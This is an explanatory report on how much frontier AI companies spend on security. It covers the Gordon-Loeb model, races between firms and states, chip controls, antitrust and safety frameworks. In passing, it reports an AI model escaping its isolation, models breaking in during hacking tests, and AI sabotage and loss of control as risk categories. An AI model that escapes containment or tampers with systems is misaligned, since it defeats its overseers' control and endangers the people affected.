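As an invented example, suppose v is 0.3, a is 0.01, and a theft would cost Quillmere $2,000 million (L). Then vLa is 6, and its square root is about 2.45. Quillmere should spend about $145 million, which would reduce the chance of a breach from 30 to 12 per cent.

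Suppose the theft would cost everyone, including Quillmere, a total of 20,000. The best spending for society would then be about 675, which would cut the chance of a breach to 4 per cent. The extra 530 would prevent about 1,675 of expected harm, but Quillmere would pay the full 530 and receive only a tenth of the benefit. Its own expected cost would rise from about 390 to about 750, so its managers could still choose to spend 145 even if they understood the risk perfectly and made no mistakes.

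Gordon and Loeb also found that the best spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss in the two families of formulas they studied. For the formula used here, the ceiling is 25 per cent. Quillmere's expected loss without extra spending is 0.3 × 2,000, or 600, and the 145 that is best for Quillmere is 24 per cent of that. A company that sets its budget by this rule will usually count only its own losses. The 675 that would be best for society exceeds Quillmere's expected loss, so a finance director who applied the rule would reject it.

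The rule also depends on the formula. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) constructs a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which a company should spend up to 50 per cent of its expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises that figure to close to 100 per cent. In both cases, the company can remove nearly all of the risk if it spends enough. Large one-off costs can break the rule too, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledged. If an isolated data centre cost $500 million and removed almost all of Quillmere's $600 million expected loss, Quillmere should build it, although it would cost 83 per cent of that loss.

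### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat whose likelihood the company cannot change. But a determined attacker who fails will try again or switch to another method. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 56 per cent.

The value of a also depends on the attacker. A million dollars buys a lot of protection against amateurs but very little against an intelligence service. If Quillmere's money is only a tenth as effective against a leading state, a is 0.001. With a private loss of 2,000, vLa is then 0.6. Its square root is less than 1, so the best spending is zero. With the social loss of 20,000, the best spending is about 1,450, which would cut the chance of a breach from 30 to 12 per cent. On these figures, it would make sense for Quillmere to spend nothing on resisting the attackers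 that worry governments most, even though society would want it to spend more than $1 billion.

The formula accounts only for whether a theft happens, but delaying one can be valuable too. In an interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky argued that security is worth improving even if a state could still steal the model eventually. If the theft takes months longer, the company may have a better model by then, and the thief runs more risk of getting caught. When the interviewer suggested that even a theft costing $1 billion would be cheap for a large state, Karnofsky replied that people often fail at very difficult things, whatever their budget.

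Gordon and Loeb said their model was not intended for catastrophic losses. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay more to avoid the gamble. The model's recommended spending is therefore probably too low for the worst outcomes in Anthropic's filing.

### Do AI companies underinvest?

Outsiders can't simply look up what these companies spend on their own security. In September 2026, OpenAI announced US$1 billion to help critical services in the United States defend themselves with AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That figure is easy to mistake for OpenAI's own security budget.

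According to Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, the team then consisted of two people working part-time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen members and expected to double soon.

Ladish guessed in the same talk that most leading AI companies were between SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, and SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates. He thought their incentives might get them to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He put the cost of SL5 at about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that he was unsure. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that did not.

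In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, also reported that many technical staff at leading AI companies privately thought their employers could not withstand a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker. The interviews recorded what employees thought at the time and don't establish how large the security gap is in late 2026.

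In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most companies were moving from SL2 into SL3, which was only slightly more favourable than Ladish's estimate 15 months earlier. If both were right, security improved by less than one level in that time, while the models became much more valuable to steal. But both estimates were informed guesses, and companies have added many protections since.

The companies can reply that they have a lot to lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its cash at about $131 billion. A company in that position has the motive and the money to protect its models. The $675 million in the example would be about 0.5% of that cash.

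AI companies can also point to security measures they have taken. In May 2025, Anthropic described stricter standards, called ASL-3, that included protecting model weights from theft. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired more security staff. In 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it repaired their isolation, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly for security reasons. Such a delay can cost far more than hiring a few engineers.

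This is good evidence that the companies take security seriously, but having an asset copied can cost a company less than the asset is worth. Suppose SL5 cost a company $10 billion and reduced the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. SL5 would pay for itself only if a theft would cost the company more than $50 billion, or about nine months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company that kept its own copy and went on selling access might lose much less, especially if it were about to release a better model. The theft of research methods could do more lasting damage.

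A shortage of experts may also limit companies' security. Karnofsky said that demand for security specialists far exceeded supply. If Quillmere doubles its security budget but mostly pays higher salaries to the same people, it gets little extra protection. In the formula, this means a lower value of a. A company could therefore have weak security even if it is willing to spend more.

A breach doesn't prove that a company spent too little. Quillmere would still have a 4 per cent chance of losing its weights even after spending the ideal amount. Failing to take a cheap precaution that the company already knows about is stronger evidence of underspending. OpenAI's shared login details and its failed automatic shutdown are examples. Fixing these problems mainly requires staff time and regular testing, which are easy to put off when a team is busy, as Repenning and Sterman found in factories.

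Whether companies spend too little therefore depends on the threat. They have strong reasons to prevent sabotage, extortion and theft by competitors, and there is little public evidence that they knowingly underspend on these. They probably do spend too little on stopping the most capable states, because much of the benefit would go to other people. Their low security levels don't prove this, because RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 at any price. But Ladish understood RAND to mean that the necessary research might take up to five years, so a company that waits until its models are dangerous enough to justify SL5 will be too late. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

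### What would change the calculation?

Governments could require a minimum level of security, but they could also change companies' financial incentives. The table applies several such changes to the original Quillmere example, one at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the inputs are still invented.

| Change | Effect in the formula | Best spending for Quillmere | Chance of a breach |
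|---|---|---|---|
| None | L is 2,000 | 145 | 12% |
| Liability for half the harm to others | L rises to 11,000 | 474 | 5% |
| Insurance that pays 80 per cent of Quillmere's loss, at a fixed premium | L falls to 400 | 10 | 27% |
| Disclosure that costs Quillmere 1,000 in lost sales after a breach | L rises to 3,000 | 200 | 10% |
| A public subsidy for half of all security spending | Each dollar of z costs 50 cents | 246, of which Quillmere pays 123 | 9% |
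| Public research that doubles the effect of spending | a rises to 0.02 | 123 | 9% |

Liability deals with the externality most directly, because it makes the company pay for harm to others. If Quillmere had to pay for all of that harm, its best choice would be to spend 675, which is also the best amount for society. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If Quillmere's assets were worth only 5,000, it would act as if L were 5,000 and spend about 287, even if the damages could be much larger. Victims would also struggle to prove that an attacker used Quillmere's stolen model, especially if a state had stolen it in secret. A law could reduce this burden of proof by making the company prove that it had taken proper care, much as American banks had to prove their case against customers.

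Insurance can make matters worse if the premium stays the same whatever Quillmere does, because the insurer then bears most of the loss and Quillmere has almost no reason to spend on security. If the insurer inspects Quillmere and reduces the premium as the risk falls, the incentive returns. The inspector may also know from other clients which defences work, and sharing that knowledge would raise *a*. Insurers need experience of similar losses to set such a premium, but they have very little for the largest AI risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Insurance is therefore more promising for leaks of customer data, where insurers have years of claims to learn from.

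Disclosure helps buyers tell a secure company from an insecure one. It also shows other companies which attacks succeed, so they can spend their money better. But if a rule covers only breaches, companies have less reason to look for thefts, because they must announce any they find. Reports on the defences themselves, written by an inspector the company did not choose, would avoid this problem, though they would have to leave out details that an attacker could use. Disclosure helps people who are not customers the least, because they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

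A subsidy makes security cheaper for a company, but some of the public money replaces what the company would have spent anyway. In the example, if the government pays half, total spending rises by about 100, while Quillmere's own contribution falls from 145 to 123. Quillmere bears only a tenth of the loss, so the government would have to pay 90 per cent to raise total spending to 675. Subsidies at that rate would give large sums to some of the world's richest companies.

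Public research looks like a better use of the money. In the example, doubling the effect of each dollar lets Quillmere spend less and still be safer, which also shows that a security budget is a poor measure of security. One candidate is special hardware for protecting weights, which every developer could use but no single company has enough reason to pay for alone. A government can also provide things that are hard to buy, such as a test attack by its own intelligence service. Ladish considered this kind of help essential for SL5 because ordinary testers are less skilled than the best state hackers and can't legally plant spies in a company. He favoured a partnership, partly because government agencies have had serious breaches themselves and partly because he did not want any government to have sole control of such a powerful technology.

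## How does competition between firms and between states change security?

The Gordon-Loeb model calculates how much a single company should spend on security, but it leaves out competitors. A company that spends three months moving its weights to safer servers may lose customers to a rival that spends that time on its next model. Similarly, a government that makes its AI companies work more carefully may worry that another country will overtake its own.

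### Two companies and one prize

Suppose Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, and an equally capable rival called Tarnbeck are competing for a market worth 100. Each can choose to be fast or secure. If they make the same choice, each expects 50. If they choose differently, the fast company expects 70 and the secure one 30. The chance of a serious breach is 30 per cent for a fast company and 10 per cent for a secure one.

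If a company loses 40 in a breach, the expected loss is 12 for a fast company and 4 for a secure one. The table shows what each company expects to have left, with Quillmere's figure first.

| Breach costs 40 | Tarnbeck is secure | Tarnbeck is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quillmere is secure | 46, 46 | 26, 58 |
| Quillmere is fast | 58, 26 | 38, 38 |

Quillmere does better by being fast whatever Tarnbeck does. It gets 58 instead of 46 if Tarnbeck is secure, and 38 instead of 26 if Tarnbeck is fast. The same is true for Tarnbeck, so both choose speed and get 38 each, although they would have had 46 each if both had been secure. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both sides are careful and well informed.

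The result changes if a breach costs the company 120.

| Breach costs 120 | Tarnbeck is secure | Tarnbeck is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quillmere is secure | 38, 38 | 18, 34 |
| Quillmere is fast | 34, 18 | 14, 14 |

Security is now the better choice for both companies, whatever the other does. Choosing speed always adds 20 to a company's expected market share and 20 percentage points to its risk of a breach, so these effects cancel out when the loss from a breach is exactly 100.

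Only damage to the company itself counts towards that 100. Suppose a theft does 120 of damage, but 80 of it falls on hospitals that criminals attack with the stolen model. The first table then applies again, and both companies choose speed. The expected harm to the hospitals is 48, compared with 16 if both companies had chosen security. Competition makes this harm harder to reduce voluntarily. If Quillmere's managers cared about the hospitals and chose security while its competitor chose speed, Quillmere's expected result would fall from 38 to 26.

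The result depends heavily on the invented 70–30 split. If a fast company could expect only 55 and its secure rival 45, speed would add 5 instead of 20, and both companies would choose security whenever they would lose more than 25 from a breach. The danger is therefore greatest when a company would lose a large part of the market through a small delay.

An agreement to be secure would raise both companies' payoffs from 38 to 46 in the first table, but each could then gain 12 by secretly breaking it. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 24 to remove the incentive to cheat. Similarly, Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and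 country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

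Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the paper's formulas to four invented races.

| Race | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
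|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two less hostile teams (e = 0.5, μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five hostile teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two less hostile teams, with skill mattering less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows of the table, but less dangerous in the last.

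This result gives a company a reason besides profit to hide its progress from spies, at least when rivals are hostile or skill matters a lot. But as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement. An inspector who checks whether Quillmere is keeping a promise to be careful may have to test its newest model, which would reveal the information Quillmere most wants to hide. Quillmere could let inspectors report whether it kept its promise without publishing the model's scores.

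The model covers disasters caused by the winner's own AI and leaves out theft, but its formula for when every team's capability is known shows what theft could do. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses precautions of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures hostility between teams. With hostile teams (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.8 chooses precautions of 0.8 and has a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the runner-up steals enough to halve the gap, the leader's precautions fall to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. The leader has to know about the theft to react this way, though a strong suspicion might have the same effect.

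### What a stolen lead does to a race

A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to be careful. If Quillmere is six months ahead, it can take two months to fix a fault and still be four months ahead. But if someone gives a rival the weights of its best model, Quillmere may feel it has no time to spare.

A single theft could remove most of a lead in AI, because leads are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

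Theft can also defeat the purpose of slowing down. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that even if a company never builds a dangerous model, bad actors could steal its algorithmic innovations and use them to cause harm. A government that asks companies to hold back should therefore first check that their research is well protected.

The early nuclear arms race shows how a theft can lead to escalation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test in August 1949 used a close copy of it. Five months later President Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb without Fuchs, but probably later.

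In theory, theft could also slow a race. A company that expects its discoveries to be stolen has less to gain from making them, and a rival that can easily steal them has less reason to do its own research. This effect is probably weak in AI at present, because a company can earn a lot from a new model in the months before anyone copies it.

### Why chip controls can make theft more attractive

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models, but they also increase the value of anything that reduces the number of chips they need.

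Suppose a Chinese company needs 100,000 chips to match Quillmere's model within three months but has only 50,000. If it stole a training method that halves the computing power required, 50,000 would be enough. If the company could buy 50,000 more chips at $30,000 each, stealing the method would be worth at most $1.5 billion. If it can't buy the chips at any price, the method is worth whatever the company would gain from having the model on time, which could be far more. Stolen weights save even more chips because they replace the whole training run, and distillation can replace part of it.

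But chip controls also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model or method. A company with few chips can't serve a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, and it can run fewer experiments with a stolen method. An intelligence service that wants a model for a few hundred hackers needs far fewer chips, so the controls do little to limit it. They may therefore raise the threat from intelligence services more than the threat from commercial rivals.

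There is little direct evidence on how much US chip export controls have increased theft. US agencies say Chinese distillation campaigns have been running since at least late 2024, two years after the first controls, but American models also became much more worth copying in that time. Linwei Ding began copying Google's chip files in May 2022, before the controls existed.

When one way around a chip shortage is blocked, the others become more valuable. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that the case for protecting weights gets stronger if Chinese companies can no longer distil American models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, which the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According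 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, three bills that Amodei supports would tighten the chip rules further. The controls may still be worth having, but a government that tightens them should expect more attempts at theft and help companies prepare.

### Could states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

A state that can't catch up with a rival may try to slow it down instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such interference to keep the peace.

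Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to sabotage a rival's race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The rival could lose control of that AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They argue that if every state expects this response, none will try to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

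They argue that the major AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether a state could tell when to act against a rival's AI project. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a training run about to produce superintelligence may look much like any other. A state that misjudges a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. More spying would help states judge this, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous.

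Sabotage may also cause only a delay. Stuxnet did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and an AI company can keep backups or spread its training across several sites.

The nuclear comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that a state threatens to retaliate after an attack under mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM it would have to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone and may belong to a nuclear power. The rival may not believe the threat, and carrying it out could start a war. Supporters can reply that an uncertain threat still discourages some reckless projects, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not the strategy has a name. The argument is stronger as a warning about what states might do than as a plan for keeping them safe.

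Competition between states also creates a problem for a company's security team. Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights kept from terrorists and small hostile states, but their form of deterrence works only if major powers can observe and damage each other's projects. A data centre that no state could enter would weaken that deterrence. A rival losing its covert options might attack before the defences were finished, or use missiles.

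Quillmere should protect its weights, data and training systems against everyone. If it left a weakness that it thought only major powers could use, criminals might find it too, especially with help from AI. If governments decide that rivals need reassurance, they can instead exchange facts such as the location of data centres and the number of chips in each, which would not let anyone into Quillmere's network.

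A security team that takes sabotage seriously also needs to work with the researchers who diagnose failed training runs. If a model turns out worse than expected, they should check for tampering before abandoning the method behind it. Sabotage could also damage the part of training that makes a model obey its developer, which might cause the loss of control the saboteur wanted to prevent.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

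In November 2026, Anthropic showed that a leading company will sometimes slow down alone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, so its new shareholders would bear some of the cost.

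The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said securing the model's weights was one of the two main reasons for it, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Others thought the delay would have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

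The group expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new model for AI research. In the group's forecasting model, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

These estimates measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, so they are little help in judging how well Anthropic will protect them. Six weeks is long enough to delete unneeded copies of old weights, shorten access lists and tighten limits on outbound data, but too short to build a shielded data centre or arrange government clearances for staff. The delay could make theft noticeably harder for criminals or employees, but not much harder for the most capable states.

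The low estimate also makes the decision easier to explain. Suppose being secure lowered Quillmere's expected market share by only 2 points instead of 20, leaving it with 48 against a fast rival. At a breach cost of 40, it would have 44 left after expected breaches, compared with 38 if both companies were fast. It would then choose security out of self-interest, even without an agreement. Anthropic's delay therefore shows that companies will accept a modest loss, but not that they would give up a large part of their lead.

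One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators could help settle such questions, and Anthropic has begun giving some of them access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also lost time that autumn when it stopped training its strongest models after one of them escaped. It is still unclear what Anthropic would do if a competitor were pulling ahead.

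### When cooperation may be illegal

The companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to be secure, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

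The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to competitors agreeing among themselves.

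Public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared timetable or a secret meeting would be. But even a weak lawsuit costs money and may discourage executives from discussing safety with rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies did not need to wait for one.

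Officials were suspicious of the AI companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

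Their suspicion is reasonable because companies have used safety as an excuse before. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on agreements between AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One argued that the 1978 ruling might stop courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

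Firms can cooperate on much of their security without agreeing to limit competition. If one AI company tells a rival which payment cards a group used while copying its model, both can block the group and still compete as hard. An agreement to release no new model before March, however, would limit what customers can buy. The law should treat the two differently, but a cautious lawyer may advise against both if the boundary between them is unclear.

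A bill introduced in July 2026 would give companies that share information about AI threats some protection from antitrust claims. Senator Schiff's office, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), explains that existing law allows companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for AI threats such as distillation. The bill would create an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued but could defeat the claim by proving that it had cooperated in good faith solely to address a security risk the bill covers.

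Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, who supports the bill, argued that companies would also "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to Senator Banks's office (2026). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports it. The bill seems a better first step than a broad exemption, since it would help companies deal with attacks without letting them divide up the market. It would not resolve the two-company game, because each company could share every warning it had and still choose speed.

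### Does rivalry make companies more secure?

Competition can also strengthen security. A company guards its methods because competitors would use them, and the more its lead depends on a secret, the more its situation resembles the one in the second table, where security is the better choice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI tightened its internal controls faster after DeepSeek released R1. To win business customers, companies have also offered stricter limits on data retention.

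Amodei argues that a company can deliberately start a "Race to the Top". When new recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also accepts that companies face commercial pressure to cut corners, and that the method works best for a leading company, whose progress speeds up the whole field.

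Mowshowitz replies that this encourages rivals to race on capability as well as safety, which isn't worth it if the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

Recruits, like customers, can't see much of a company's security, so it is harder for companies to compete on security than on published safety tests. Engineers who have worked at several companies know more, and their choices about where to work could put some pressure on the companies with the weakest security.

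Rivalry mainly encourages a company to protect what a competitor could use, so it does little to protect users' private chats. It can also lead companies to hide their breaches, which prevents others from learning from them. For example, OpenAI's silence about the 2023 intrusion delayed any checks other developers might have made of their own messaging systems.

States also protect what keeps them ahead, but even a strong motive doesn't guarantee success. The American atomic bomb project divided its work into compartments and watched its staff closely. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs still got in, because he arrived with a British team and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting. An AI company that trusts a partner's background checks takes the same risk.

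A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has good reason to help them with security, but that goal can also make it unwilling to accept delays. According to Huamani, the Trump administration has openly said it wants American companies to outpace China's, so it may want their models better protected without giving them more time to protect them.

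## Which threats do company policies and laws cover, and which should come first?

Competition gives companies uneven reasons to protect themselves, so their public commitments and legal obligations matter. Many frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they will test for and what protections they will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these frameworks and lists the security of model weights among the elements they share. The companies agree much less about whom to protect the weights from.

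### What four companies promise

The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). xAI represents the weaker companies because it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded Anthropic highest. The entry on DeepMind's attackers draws on a newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which describes DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks, Security Level 2+, as RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

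| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Attackers listed | Small teams, opportunistic thieves and its own AI models. Its advice to the whole industry adds top states and insiders up to the chief executive | Employees and contractors | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for misuse risks | States, sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and "other foreseeable actors" |
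| Attackers excluded or omitted | Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for states, under a 2025 exclusion | States, criminals and rival companies | States, in the standard for misuse risks | None stated |
| Main assets | Weights | Weights, training data and customer data | Weights | Weights, user content and the model's written reasoning |
| User data | In other policies | Included | In other policies | Included |
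| Distillation | Handled separately | Not mentioned | Outside its stated security aims | Included |
| AI agents | Sabotage by AI is a risk category | Sandboxes, plus a "loss of control" risk category | Misalignment is a risk category | Sandboxed tests, plus a "loss of control" risk category |

xAI has the longest list of attackers, although its overall grade was among the worst. The grade covers much more than security, so it does not prove that xAI's network is weak. But a list costs little to write. xAI promises to keep a written goal that identifies the attackers it defends against, and to review it every year, without stating publicly how strong an attack its defences should withstand.

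Anthropic is more specific, but its strictest measures are recommendations. It thinks developers would probably need security close to SL4 if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or a world-leading weapons specialist, but it does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally. For a model that could replace its researchers, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, which it said in April it had launched (Anthropic, 2026). It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for misbehaviour by staff or AI systems.

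The original 2023 policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that the highest security level was not yet possible. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

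Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard covered criminal groups and ordinary employees but not states that specifically targeted the company. In May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It argued that a chemical or biological catastrophe was most likely if many people got access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

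That reasoning doesn't cover an employee who publishes the stolen file instead of keeping it, because everyone with enough chips can then run the model without its safeguards. Version 3.4 does not repeat the exclusion, but Anthropic promises in it to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the minimum it promises is still based on a standard with this gap.

DeepMind's framework has a different kind of loophole. It recommends security levels but lets DeepMind accept a lower one if that level matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every company used that test, they could all stay at the same low level and call their security adequate.

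A company may still address a threat that the table shows as a gap. Anthropic dropped distillation from its lower ASL-2 security standard in October 2024, because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough, and later built its defences against copying outside the framework. Its privacy terms cover users' data. But Anthropic can drop a defence that it describes only in a blog post more easily than one in the framework, because its board has to approve any change to the framework and the company publishes a log of those changes.

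Anthropic reports on its AI agents every three to six months. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", partly because of the break-ins during its hacking tests, according to SiliconANGLE.

OpenAI wrote its framework mainly to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. The 2025 version of that policy required security controls for models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, but did not yet specify what OpenAI would do at the more dangerous "Critical" level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

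### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company uses cybersecurity to stop insiders or outsiders from altering or taking unreleased model weights. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

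A theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If a gang copied the weights of Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, Quillmere would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. By then, the state could do little to prevent the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

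A federal law could replace or absorb these rules. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in June 2026 that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI published the proposal the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, while two members of Congress were circulating their own draft bill.

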